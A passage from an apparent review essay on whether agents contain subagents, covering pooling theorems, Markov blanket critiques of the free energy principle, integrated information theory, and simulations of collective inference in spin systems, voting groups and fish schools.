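Theorem 11 of the paper is about the opposite operation, splitting an agent into subagents. It applies to any distribution that gives every outcome in a finite set a positive probability. Such a distribution can be split among any number of subagents, from two up, with any weights as long as at least two are positive. The subagents' distributions pool to the original, and they all differ from one another and from the original.

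The pool of parts A and B shows how easy this is. Multiplying the pool's probability of high pressure by 3, dividing its probability of low pressure by 3, and rescaling gives part A. Doing the reverse gives part B. Factors other than 3 give other pairs of subagents with the same pool.

| Factor | One subagent (steady, high, low) | The other subagent | Gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.923, 0.062, 0.015 | 0.923, 0.015, 0.062 | 0.02 |
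| 3 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.900, 0.010, 0.090 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.748, 0.249, 0.002 | 0.748, 0.002, 0.249 | 0.08 |

Splitting these subagents in the same way gives four, then eight, and so on. Theorem 11 doesn't guarantee that the subagents gain from being together. Adding that requirement wouldn't identify the real subagents in this example, because both subagents gain in every row.

So being able to divide an agent into subagents is no evidence that it contains any. Markov blankets have a similar problem, because we can often draw them in more than one way. McGregor and colleagues found something comparable for goals, since any behaviour is optimal for some goal in some imaginary world.

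A defender could answer that a description can be useful without being unique. When a rope pulls a boat north-east, a sailor can treat the pull as one force to the north and another to the east, or split it along any other pair of directions, and still get the right total. But the sailor can see that there is only one rope.

An experimenter could test whether an agent's subagents are real by interfering with them. Suppose the experimenter could switch off one of the two subagents in the table and let the other act alone. High pressure would then occur about 6%, 9% or 25% of the time, depending on whether the right factor was 2, 3 or 10. If one of these predictions came true, that would be a reason to call the corresponding pair of subagents real and to treat the other pairs as only arithmetic. If nothing inside the agent could be switched off separately, there would be no reason to prefer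 any pair. The experiment is difficult because a living part often behaves differently on its own.

Lee and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks, in particular large language models. The last step of such a network usually turns a list of scores into probabilities, so splitting the scores into a sum amounts to logarithmic pooling. They treat a model's "personas" as subagents and show that if the model's overall behaviour has to stay almost the same, strengthening a benevolent persona must be offset by weakening similar personas or strengthening an opposed one. But they describe "persona" as a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, and don't claim that every such component corresponds to an identifiable circuit in the network.

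### What a theory of nested agents has to supply

Jan Kulveit leads a research group that works on the mathematics of complex systems made up of people and AI systems (Filan, 2024, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*). *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) is about systems with at least two layers where it is useful to think of both as agents. This applies Dennett's criterion to both the whole system, or "superagent", and the subagents that compose it. The superagent need not be more capable than its subagents. A university's tea society, for instance, has some agency, but much less than any of its members. Kulveit thinks that there is no good mathematical formalism for such systems, and that AI alignment needs one. One reviewer of the essay doubts that hierarchy deserves so much emphasis, but agrees that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as a single agent.

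Richard Ngo, a co-author of the pooling paper, wrote the 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*. A theory is scale-free if the same description applies to agents of every size. The pooling paper motivates such a theory with the hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences, behaviours and ways of learning. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* lists Ngo's and Kulveit's essays under the same research agenda and estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers work on it.

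Wentworth's committees don't meet Ngo's requirement as they stand. Each member has a utility function but the committee may not, so the whole is a different kind of thing from its parts. If several committees form a larger one and every member keeps a veto, the result is one big committee, and the division into smaller committees makes no difference. The contract between David and John would change this, because a committee with a utility function can join a larger committee as a single member.

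In Cartesian frames, a subagent of a subagent is also a subagent of the whole agent, so the structure repeats at every scale. But the frames contain no goals, so they can't meet Kulveit's requirement that it be useful to treat both layers as agents.

Logarithmic pooling comes closest to what Kulveit and Ngo want. A pool of distributions is also a distribution, so it can join a larger pool, and every layer has preferences. But the theory doesn't explain how an agent senses and corrects things over time, because Lee and colleagues analyse the pooling at one fixed moment. To describe the kidney's salt loop, for example, it would have to explain how each part's distribution changes with what the part senses, and how the whole and its parts alter one another over time.

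## Whether the boundaries are there to be found, and who draws them

Pools and committees describe subagents without locating them in the body. To ask whether a kidney or a cell is an agent, we first need to know where it ends, and the most developed proposal is that it ends at a Markov blanket. Critics have challenged the proposal's assumptions that organs and cells have blankets, that blankets pick out organs and cells rather than arbitrary pieces of tissue, and that a blanket can stay with a part that moves or replaces its material.

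### Separate but still correlated

The inside of a cell and the fluid around it affect each other only through the membrane. In his early papers, Friston inferred from this kind of separation that the inside and the outside are conditionally independent given the membrane's state. That doesn't follow, because the membrane's present state may reveal little about its past.

Suppose two houses on the same street don't affect each other or noticeably affect the air, but both slowly warm up and cool down with it. If the air is at its usual temperature now and the first house is still warm, the air was probably warmer earlier, so the second house is probably warm too. Knowing the air's present temperature doesn't make the houses' temperatures independent, because both still depend on its earlier temperature.

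With μ and η for the houses and b for the air, all measured as deviations from their usual temperatures, the equations could be:

- rate of change of μ = −μ + b + noise
- rate of change of b = −b + noise
- rate of change of η = −η + b + noise

If the noise is equally strong in all three and b has a variance of 1, the covariance of μ and η is 0.5. Of this, b accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.25. The remaining 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.2 between the houses once b is known. With three beads on springs, the remainder was exactly zero because the beads push back on each other, whereas the houses don't affect the air.

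*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) gives a similar example with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. It has none of the direct influences that the free energy principle rules out, yet by the paper's precision matrix, the internal and external variables have a correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket (the sensory and active variables). In the paper's opposite example, the internal and external variables influence each other directly, about a sixth as strongly as most of the other variables do, but are independent given the blanket. The two examples show that neither meaning of "blanket" guarantees the other.

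Friston and two co-authors accept this in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, but reply that the principle applies only to systems with both properties. They admit that early versions didn't make this explicit. They also describe a class of systems with both properties. In these systems, the circulating flow can link external states with sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air. It can also link internal states with active states, as when a pacemaker in the brain drives breathing. It can't link states in one pair with states in the other.

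This reply protects the principle from the counterexample by narrowing the principle's scope. A stricter version rules out any circulation between the blanket and the states on either side of it. Biehl and colleagues prove that under this version, if the forbidden influences are also absent, sensory states can't directly influence internal states and active states can't directly influence external ones. The four groups of states then form a chain, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" questionable. Friston and his co-authors think such chains may be common, and suggest as an example a bacterium whose membrane is sensory and whose protein filaments just beneath it are active. But a rock's outer layer and the layer under it form the same kind of chain.

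In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa work out exactly when a lack of direct influence produces a blanket, for linear systems with a Gaussian distribution. If an internal state μ doesn't directly influence an external state η, the two are conditionally independent when

Σ Q(η, i) × H(i, μ) = 0

The sum covers every state i except η. Each term multiplies the circulation between η and i by the statistical link between i and μ. In the four-variable counterexample, two terms are nonzero, about 0.05 for the sensory variable and −0.19 for the active one. They add up to −0.14, which is the value of the precision matrix entry that would have to be zero.

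The terms all vanish if there is no circulation, but otherwise they have to cancel each other out. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest kind that can be out of equilibrium. They found that the principle's requirements hold only in a very narrow range of parameters, where a system and its surroundings influence each other far more symmetrically than an animal and its surroundings do.

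*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* adds two nonlinear examples. The first joins two copies of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket in this joined system by approximating its distribution with a Gaussian, but an estimate from ten million simulated trajectories shows that the two insides remain dependent given the blanket. The second is a network of six units that switch between two values, with no direct connections between inside and outside. The blanket is exact when the connections are symmetric, but when they are asymmetric, the dependence between inside and outside tends to grow as the network moves further from equilibrium. Living things are also far from equilibrium, although a cell has far more than six variables.

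### Are large systems different?

Ramstead and colleagues, who support the principle, accept that blankets are rare in systems with few variables but hold that nearly all those with many have them.

The main argument comes from Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*. He takes the sum that Heins and Da Costa derived and divides it by the largest value it could have. The result is an average of n − 1 numbers between −1 and 1, where n is the number of variables in the system. If these numbers are independent and zero on average, the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, much as heads and tails even out over many tosses of a coin. The probability that the average differs from zero by more than ε is then less than

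2 × exp(−(n − 1) ε² / 2)

For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.013 with 1,001 variables and below 10⁻²¹ with 10,001. To cover every pair of internal and external variables, Sakthivadivel multiplies the limit by the number of pairs. The result is still tiny in a large enough system, because the limit shrinks exponentially as variables are added. He calls a boundary with a small average a weak Markov blanket. It allows some exchange between inside and outside, which living things need.

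Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, treats Sakthivadivel's result as proof that essentially all sufficiently large systems have blankets in the appropriate sense, and suggests that these "soft blankets" could even help with the case of candle flames. Sakthivadivel himself is more careful. He says that his assumptions fit a particular class of complex systems, not physical systems in general, and that he has proved only that those systems are well separated relative to their size.

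That qualification matters because enlarging a system can give it a weak blanket without separating the internal and external variables any better. Suppose we put the four variables from the counterexample into a system with 9,997 others that don't interact with them. The sum for the internal and external variables is still −0.14, and their conditional correlation is still 0.15, but dividing the sum by the largest value it could have with 10,001 variables makes it look negligible.

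Heins and Da Costa give a more physical reason to expect blankets. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, most entries of Q and H may be zero, in which case most of the products are also zero and don't have to cancel. They leave open whether real systems are local in this way. If nearly every large system did have a blanket, having one would be poor evidence that a system is an agent.

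### A test on spots that grow and divide

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) looked for blankets in a large simulation with only local interactions. In the Gray-Scott model, two chemicals spread across a surface. One serves as food, and the other converts it into more of itself and gradually decays. Under some conditions the second chemical gathers into spots, which grow, divide, compete for food and die. This system should have a blanket around each of its "organisms" if any simple system does.

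Pearson simulated the chemicals on a grid of about a million points. His program outlined the spots in 500 snapshots, which gave 96,315 observations. For each one, it measured the average concentration of the second chemical in the spot's core and in a ring just outside the spot. He then estimated the mutual information between the two averages, which is zero only if they are independent. The last column gives the correlations that Gaussian variables with the same mutual information would have.

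| What we know about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flow of both chemicals across it | 0.130 | 0.48 |
| Concentration of both chemicals on it | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Knowing the flow makes the inside and the outside more dependent on each other. The flow results from the difference in concentration between the two sides, so anyone who knows the flow and the concentration on one side can infer something about the other. Adenosine and stretch become related in the same way once we know how narrow an arteriole is. The concentration on the outline works better as a blanket, but it removes only about a fifth of the dependence.

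Pearson next tried thicker boundaries. He took a band of the surface around each spot and measured how much the core still depended on the region beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this with disks of the same size placed where there were no spots.

| Width of the band, in grid points | 0 (flow only) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence for spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
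| Dependence for disks without spots | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The negative values are estimation error. A spot's radius is about 21 points, so a band roughly as thick as the radius screens the spot from what lies beyond. This supports the claim that local interactions produce approximate blankets. But an empty disk also has a blanket, and needs a thinner band, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish a spot from an empty disk.

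Pearson also computed a free energy for each spot. It rose before the spot divided and fell afterwards, as a supporter might hope. But a much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve. Both measures also depended partly on the spot's size. The chemical equations already determine everything the spots do, so the free energy is not evidence that the spots infer anything.

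The results hold for a second method of outlining the spots, but they come from one model under one set of conditions. Pearson also looked only at single moments, and he reduced each boundary to a few averages, so a fuller description of a thin boundary might screen better.

A complete record of the air's temperature would make the two houses independent, even though its present temperature doesn't. More generally, the inside and the outside of a system stay independent given the whole history of the sensory and active states if they start out independent, the noise in the system's four groups is independent, and there are none of the forbidden influences. This is because each influence belongs either to the inside's exchange with the blanket or to the outside's, so no term in the probability of the histories involves both the inside and the outside. The drawback is that the blanket is then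 a whole history rather than a surface at one moment.

To find out whether a muscle cell in an artery wall has a blanket, experimenters could record the calcium inside it, the adenosine outside it and the state of its membrane. They would then check whether the adenosine still helps to predict the calcium once they know the membrane's state, first at one moment and then over longer stretches of its past. Any remaining dependence might mean they had missed something in the membrane, so it would count against a blanket only if it didn't shrink as the recordings improved. For a kidney, they would record the pressure, chemistry and nerve activity where its vessels and nerves enter and leave, then check whether also knowing the heart's activity improved predictions of how much the kidney filters.

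### Fourteen boundaries in a chain of seven

Even a system with perfect blankets may have too many of them. In a row of seven beads, with springs joining each bead only to its neighbours, we can choose beads 3 and 4 as the inside. Beads 2 and 5 are then their blanket, and beads 1, 6 and 7 are the outside. The same works for any run of beads that doesn't reach either end of the row, except the run from bead 2 to bead 6, whose blanket is beads 1 and 7, leaving nothing outside. That allows five single beads, four pairs, three runs of three and two runs of four, or 14 possible insides in all.

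A chain of 100 beads has 4,850 such runs. The number grows faster in less orderly systems, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* describes it as growing combinatorially with the number of components. The runs also don't all fit into one set of nested layers. The pair of beads 2 and 3 shares a bead with the pair 3 and 4, but neither pair contains the other, so the same chain can be divided into parts within parts in many ways.

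If the springs between beads 3, 4 and 5 were much stiffer than the rest, these three beads would move almost as one, and most people would call them a part. Yet all 14 runs would keep their blankets, because a blanket depends on which springs exist and not on how stiff they are. Simon's idea of near-decomposability better explains why people would single out these three beads, since they interact strongly with one another and weakly with everything else.

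This is awkward for the claim that every layer with a blanket is an agent to some degree. If beads 3 and 4 are a rudimentary agent, beads 2 and 3 are another. A supporter can accept all 14 as agents or add a condition that excludes most of them, in which case the condition, rather than the blanket, determines which parts are agents.

### A scientist's tool or a boundary in the world?

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues make a more general version of this criticism. They believe free energy researchers confuse features of their models with features of the systems they are modelling. They use "Pearl blanket" for a set of variables in a scientist's model, and "Friston blanket" for a supposedly real boundary between a system and its surroundings.

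A small change to a model of the kidney shows why the difference matters. If salt raises adenosine directly in the model, salt belongs to adenosine's Pearl blanket. If a physiologist adds ATP as a step between the two, ATP replaces salt in the blanket. The blanket changes because the physiologist chose a more detailed model, even though the kidney is the same.

Bruineberg and colleagues connect this with two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use blankets to simplify their own calculations about a system, or to describe the model that an animal might use. In "inference within a model", the system itself is a model of its surroundings, and the blanket is its actual edge. The first programme is well supported by evidence but can't settle where an organism or a mind ends. The second could, but only with extra assumptions about what real boundaries are. Its philosophical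 conclusions would rest on those assumptions and wouldn't follow from the mathematics of blankets alone.

One reply is that nobody should expect a single boundary. Ramstead and co-authors argued in 2019 that a living thing has boundaries at many scales, and that which one matters depends on what we want to explain. Ramstead later proposed reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". When a brain tracks the state of the body's organs, those organs are inside the body but external to the tracking states. On this reading, a kidney can at once be external to the brain, part of the body, and inside its own blanket.

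The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 2017 that the boundaries of living agents are neither unique nor fixed. He had in mind animals that metamorphose, such as insects whose larvae look nothing like the adults. Such an animal survives by exchanging one boundary for another, so its identity can't depend on keeping the same one.

These replies fit the idea of nested agents well, because a body with agents at several layers must have several boundaries. Making them also means conceding much of the criticism. If we choose the boundary according to our interests, then whether a kidney is a separate thing depends partly on what we are studying. But once we have fixed the variables, whether a run of beads has a blanket is a fact that anyone can check and get wrong. Ramstead seems to want more than this. He agrees that the free energy principle is fundamentally a method of modelling, but he also says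 that being a separate physical thing requires some conditional independence from the environment. The chain shows that such independence is easy to have, so it can't be what makes one part more of a thing than another.

Pearson's method suggests how to look for boundaries that don't depend on our interests. An experimenter could draw many possible surfaces in and around a cell, describe each with the same number of measurements, and compare how well they screen one side from the other. If screening were much better at the membrane than a micrometre to either side, that would be good evidence that the membrane is such a boundary. If screening changed only gradually, the membrane would still matter to the cell's chemistry, but we would need a reason other than a blanket to draw the boundary there. For a kidney, the experimenter would compare the outer capsule with surfaces a centimetre inside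 and outside it.

### Things that move and replace their matter

A white blood cell that hunts a bacterium turns left or right depending on what it senses. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher in agent foundations, argued that no Markov blanket can follow anything that moves this way, and his colleague Abram Demski published the argument.

Suppose a model of the tissue has one variable for each place at each moment, recording what is there. In this model, a blanket separates one fixed set of variables from another. If the white blood cell always stayed still, or always moved right at a constant speed, we could list in advance the places it would occupy. But if it might go either way, a set that includes both routes will contain some fluid that isn't part of the cell, while a set with only one route will sometimes miss the cell altogether.

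Waiting to see which way the cell goes doesn't help, because conditional independence is a feature of the probabilities before we know the values. Once we know every value, learning one can't change our guess about another, so any set of variables would count as a blanket. Giving the model a single variable for "the cell, wherever it is" would require us to identify the cell before drawing the blanket, so the blanket would not help us find it.

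Wentworth answered that a blanket doesn't have to be a set of variables in the original model. Any quantity that makes the inside and the outside independent can serve as a blanket, and it can be calculated from many variables. "The chemistry of the cell's surface" is such a quantity, even though the surface is in a different place each time. Demski later agreed, and added a note that the argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

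Demski and Wentworth still disagreed about what remained of the argument. Wentworth thought it showed that the theory lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski replied that someone can know certain surface readings form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

Demski was more concerned about causation. In a causal model, each arrow represents what would happen if we changed something, which lets us call some variables inputs and others outputs. A quantity calculated from thousands of places has no arrows of its own. There are many ways to change "the chemistry of the cell's surface", and they could have different effects. Without a rule for such changes, the blanket may separate the inside from the outside, but we can't tell which part of it senses and which part acts. One suggestion is to build a second, large-scale causal model in which every change corresponds to a definite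 set of changes in the detailed one. That might work for a cell, but someone would still have to construct the large-scale model.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, presents an algorithm that gives every small element of a system a label, such as internal, blanket or external, and allows the label to change over time. The algorithm models each group of elements that share a label with a few hidden large-scale variables. As a Markov blanket requires, the internal and external variables influence each other only through the blanket variables. At any moment, each element follows the variables of just one group.

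An element can't change directly between internal and external. A sugar molecule entering a cell, for example, would start as external, become part of the blanket while it crosses the membrane, and then become internal. The chance of each change depends only on the large-scale state of the blanket. The algorithm alternates between improving the labels and the equations for the large-scale variables until the two fit the data. It can also sort objects into types by how their blankets behave, so two objects made of different matter can belong to the same type.

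Beck and Ramstead report that their algorithm correctly labelled the parts of several simple systems, including a Newton's cradle (a row of hanging balls that pass on a collision), a burning fuse and a simulated cell. The fuse matters most to Eisenstat's argument, because the flame moves along it and consists of new material at every moment. So a blanket can follow a thing as its location and material change, at least in simple cases.

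The algorithm assumes, however, that the large-scale variables have a blanket and looks for the labels that best fit this assumption, so it may return a boundary even for a system that has no good one. A fairer test would also fit a model in which the inside and the outside may influence each other directly, and see which model predicts new data better. Showing that the blanket influences the inside also takes experiments, because an algorithm that uses only observational data can mistake a correlation between the two for an influence.

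A white blood cell would be a good test. Researchers could film one crawling through tissue and give the algorithm the movements of the molecules in and around it, but not the position of the membrane. They could then compare the boundary the algorithm finds with the membrane itself, marked by a dye. They could also block the receptors on one side of the cell and check whether it turns as the fitted equations predict. A kidney stays in place, and its cells last much longer than the seconds blood takes to flow through it. If the algorithm consistently put those cells inside the boundary and treated the blood as passing through, without being told to, that would be evidence that the kidney has a boundary of its own.

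## Whether a whole and its parts can be agents at the same time

Even if a kidney cell, a kidney and a human body all have clear boundaries, they may not all be agents. If the body is an agent, its cells could be mere machinery, like the gears of a clock. Kirchhoff and colleagues, like Levin, instead expect to find agents inside agents throughout the body. Others have reasons to count only one layer as an agent.

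### The layer with the most integration

Integrated information theory has the most explicit rule for choosing a layer. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others developed it as a theory of consciousness. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much a system constrains itself as a whole. To calculate it, one tries every way of blocking the influence of one part of the system on the rest and finds the one that makes the least difference. Φ is the size of that difference.

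Suppose two lamps are each on whenever the other was on a moment ago. Blocking the influence in either direction changes what one of the lamps does, so Φ is above zero. Now suppose the second lamp copies the first but has no effect on it. Blocking the second lamp's influence on the first changes nothing, so Φ is zero and the theory treats the lamps as two separate things.

In integrated information theory, many overlapping sets of elements can have a Φ above zero, and so can descriptions of the same elements at different scales. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. For example, if a whole brain had a higher Φ than any of its regions or cells, the brain would be conscious but its regions and cells would not.

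*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies the theory's causal analysis to a simulated agent. Blocks drift down towards the agent one at a time. It has to catch blocks that are 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those that are 4 or 5 units wide, and it responds correctly to 97.7% of them. At the larger scale, the agent has seven elements: two sensors, two motors, and three hidden units that all influence one another. At the smaller scale, each motor and hidden unit consists of 10 to 17 logic gates, which turn on or off by fixed rules such as "on if both inputs are on". The agent has 72 elements at this scale, including the two sensors.

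The three hidden units contain 43 gates. The gates had a Φ of only 0.032, which was lower than that of the three units. When Albantakis and colleagues cut a connection between two gates inside one hidden unit, the cut directly affected only those two gates. At the larger scale, it also changed how the other two hidden units constrained that unit.

The analysis also found different causes for the agent's movements at the two scales. To move left, the agent needs one motor on and the other off. Among the gates, the analysis found a separate cause for each motor's output but no single cause for the combination. It found a single cause only among the larger units. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the gates are enough to predict the movement but not to explain why the agent moved left. This conclusion depends on their definition of a cause. Someone may feel that knowing why one motor was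 on and why the other was off already explains the movement.

The study gives only limited support to the idea that agency belongs to one layer. Albantakis and colleagues designed the gates to reproduce the behaviour of the larger units, so the result shows only that a larger scale can have a higher Φ. The 43 gates have nearly 9 trillion subsets, far too many to check, and the researchers concede that a smaller set or an intermediate scale might have a still higher Φ. They conclude only that the three units are more autonomous than their gates, so the gates could have some autonomy too. They mention the requirement of a single winner only in connection with consciousness.

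A rule that selects only one of several overlapping systems may suit consciousness better than agency. A person seems to have one stream of experience, not a slightly different one for every overlapping set of neurons. But when a goalkeeper saves a penalty, it is natural to say both that she stopped the ball and that her team did. A team could also be an agent without having any experiences.

Applying the exclusion rule to agency would also have an odd consequence, because Φ depends on a system's current state. If the three units had the highest Φ at one moment and some group of gates had it at the next, the gates would replace the units as the agent, even though the system's behaviour carried on as before.

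### Parts that share a purpose

Another argument is that an organism counts as an agent only so far as its parts share one purpose, as the philosopher Samir Okasha holds in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In 2009, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann had proposed a related way to identify organisms, by high cooperation and low conflict among the parts. Cooperation and conflict can vary separately. For example, strangers in a lift barely cooperate but also barely conflict, while business partners can quarrel often and still run a successful business together.

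The cells of a body do well on both measures because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. A muscle cell has no descendants in the next generation, but the body's sperm or eggs can pass on copies of its genes. The cooperation between cells can break down, as it does in cancer.

Conflict also occurs in healthy animals. Some male mice carry one copy of the t haplotype, a block of genes that disables sperm that lack it. More than 90% of their offspring can inherit the block, instead of the usual 50%. Two copies, however, often kill an embryo or make a male sterile. The block's spread harms the mouse's other genes. But all the genes benefit when the mouse escapes from a cat, so the mouse can have a single purpose in running away even if its genes conflict over reproduction.

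A shared purpose makes it easier to treat the whole as an agent, but it doesn't stop the parts from being agents. In a good rowing crew, everyone wants to win, and each rower is still an agent. A shared purpose does make the parts harder to recognise as agents, because if each part always does what is best for the whole, we can predict it without assuming it has a goal of its own. A part's own goals are easiest to see when they conflict with those of the whole, which is also when the whole looks least like an agent.

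### Conditions for a collective agent

Supporters of the free energy principle have tried to say when several agents make up a larger one. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* draws on work by Friston and others to give three conditions:

- **E1:** The agents influence one another only through their blankets and the surroundings they share, and never directly from one inside to another.
- **E2:** Each agent's own inference is fast compared with the interactions between agents, so that averages can replace the fast fluctuations.
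- **E3:** The group as a whole has a steady state, which means that the long-run probabilities of its different configurations stay the same.

If these conditions hold, we can construct a blanket for the group. Some of each member's sensory and active states face the other members, and some face the world outside the group. The outward-facing states form the group's blanket. The members' remaining states are internal to the group, as are the surroundings through which the members communicate. In a football team, the players' calls to one another would be internal, while what they see of their opponents would belong to the team's sensory states.

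A human body meets these conditions only roughly. Gap junctions join the interiors of neighbouring cells, contrary to E1. The kidney's loops take seconds to respond, which is fast compared with many hormones but not with nerves, so E2 holds for only some interactions. A growing child isn't in a steady state.

The larger problem is that someone who doubts that a blanket makes a cell an agent will also doubt that it makes a group of cells one. The conditions specify when the same mathematical description applies at two layers, but not whether either layer is an agent in any fuller sense. Researchers have therefore used simulations to look for something that the group infers or does.

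### A magnet made of agents

Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, built a group whose members are about as simple as agents can be. Each one is a "spin" that points up or down. It can see its neighbours but not itself, and it assumes that they all reflect one hidden fact, which is also either up or down. It works out the probability that the hidden fact is up:

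P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(ζ + γΔ)))

Here Δ is the number of the spin's neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down, γ (gamma) is how strongly those neighbours influence its belief, and ζ (zeta) is its initial bias. If three of its four neighbours point up, Δ is 2. With γ at 0.5 and no bias, the probability is 0.88. The spin then points up with that probability, so its action signals its belief to its neighbours.

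Physicists use this formula to simulate magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Heins and colleagues show that if the spins update one at a time, the group visits each configuration as often as the physics of the magnet predicts. If an experimenter holds some spins fixed, how often the others take on each configuration reflects its probability given the fixed spins. The group therefore performs a form of inference, even though each spin uses only information from its neighbours.

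Three spins in a row illustrate this. If γ is 0.5, there is no bias, and the first spin is held in the up state, then in the long run the middle spin is up 73% of the time and the last one 61%. The last spin isn't directly connected to the first, but 61% is the correct probability that it is up given that the first is up.

The result depends on specific assumptions. Two spins, for example, must trust each other equally and update at different times. With γ at 0.5, two linked spins that take turns agree 73% of the time in the long run. If they update together, each responds to where the other was a moment earlier, and they agree only half the time. Heins and colleagues also show that the equivalence depends on the spins assuming a single hidden fact.

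Even when the model works as intended, the group infers but doesn't act. Heins and colleagues call it a passive agent, not an active inference agent, and note that this conflicts with the claim that systems consist of active inference agents "all the way down". The spins are also doubtful examples of agents, since the atoms of a magnet could follow the same formula without having beliefs.

### Working out what a group wants

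In *As One and Many* (Waade, Olesen and colleagues, 2025), the group acts on something outside itself, a slot machine with three arms. The outcome that most members want comes up with probability 0.8 on one arm and 0.2 on each of the others, and the members already know these probabilities. One sensory member passes each outcome to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members, each of which votes for an arm. An active member then chooses an arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes.

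Waade and colleagues then studied the group as an experimental psychologist would study a person, using only what it observed and chose to infer which single agent would behave that way. They estimated one property, α (alpha), which measures how consistently an agent acts on its own assessment. If an agent assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the three arms, it chooses the first arm 80% of the time with an α of 1 and 59% of the time with an α of 0.5. With an α of 0, it chooses at random.

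| Set-up | The group's α |
|---|---|
| Identical members | The same as the members' α |
| Members with different α | Rises with their average, but less than in proportion |
| The active member always takes the arm with the most votes | Rises much more steeply, especially in large groups |
| Members who want different outcomes | Much lower |

A group can have a property that none of its members has. For example, large groups become more consistent under majority voting because individual errors cancel out. If each member independently picks the better of two options 60% of the time, a majority of 101 members picks it about 98% of the time.

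Conflicting preferences have the opposite effect. Suppose half the members choose the three arms with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while the other half want the opposite outcome and choose them with probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If the active member follows the votes in proportion, the group's probabilities are 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The members choose quite consistently, but the group looks like an agent with almost no preference. This fits Okasha's view that agency depends on a shared purpose. But Waade and colleagues point out that a low α can look the same as having no preference, so it may not be possible to tell from the group's choices alone whether its members disagree or are indifferent.

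Waade and colleagues measure what kind of agent the group is, but they don't test whether it is one. They put the members into a blanket by hand and didn't compare their model of the group with other kinds of model. The group and its members also operate on the same timescale, so the group doesn't meet condition E2. The internal members are active inference agents, but the sensory member only copies its input and the active member only counts votes. A group can therefore behave like an agent even if some of its essential parts aren't agents under the same theory.

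### A school of fish that finds the shade

Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dim water. A school of them can follow a moving patch of shade, although no single fish can tell which way the water gets darker. In a 2013 model of this behaviour, each fish swims more slowly where it is darker and tends to stay close to its neighbours and align with them. Heins (2026) uses a simulation based on that model in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* to ask whether the school infers the direction of darker water, even though no single fish represents it.

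Differences in speed between fish can be used to estimate how darkness changes across the school. Suppose each fish slows down by 2 units of speed for each unit of extra darkness. If one fish is a metre east of another and swims 0.6 units more slowly, the darkness increases by about 0.3 units per metre towards the east. Estimating the change from north to south requires a third fish that is not on the same east-west line. Heins's method combines many such comparisons into one estimate for the school, with a measure of its uncertainty.

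In schools of 64 fish, the estimated direction was within about 14 degrees of the true one, judging by the average match between the two. In schools of 256, it was off by nearly 60 degrees, partly because darkness increases in different directions across such a large school. When Heins shuffled the speeds among nearby fish, the estimates became useless, which confirms that they depend on which fish swims at which speed. The method also underestimated its errors in larger schools. At 128 fish, the squared errors were about three times as large as its measure of uncertainty implied.

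This shows that the school's movements contain information about the direction of the shade, but not that the school infers anything. A program could work out the wind's direction from how the stalks bend in a wheat field, and nobody would say that the field had inferred it. The school is a better candidate for inference because it then moves towards the shade. Larger schools spent more time in the dark, and this advantage shrank when Heins turned off the attraction and alignment between fish.

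Heins also used the estimate, together with the school's previous direction, to predict where the school would go next. These predictions got worse as the schools grew. He could predict fairly well how the benefit of schooling increased with group size, explaining about 90% of the variation. But he had used the same simulations to choose between versions of his model, so new simulations would be a fairer test.

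He also proposes a more direct test. An experimenter would identify a physical property of the school that could serve as its belief, such as a pattern in the speeds and positions of its members, then let the fish swim for a moment and measure the pattern again. If the pattern changed as a belief should given the new evidence, and kept doing so when the experimenter disturbed the school or the light, this would support the claim that the school itself makes the inference. So far, only Heins's program is known to make it. The program also carries over information from earlier moments, and he hasn't yet found where the school would store this.

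### One organism inside another

In pregnancy, one organism develops inside another. Ciaunica, Levin and colleagues (2024), in *Nested selves*, treat this as a case of one self-organising system nested in another, and point out that everyone begins life this way. They are especially interested in the immune systems of the mother and the fetus, which have to coordinate an exchange of resources and information that keeps both bodies viable. They propose to explain this with shared Markov blankets.

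*The fetus/infant* compares the placenta to such a blanket because it both separates the fetus from the mother and connects them, by controlling which chemical signals and nutrients pass between them. The paper places the blanket after birth at the infant's skin and the mother's breast.

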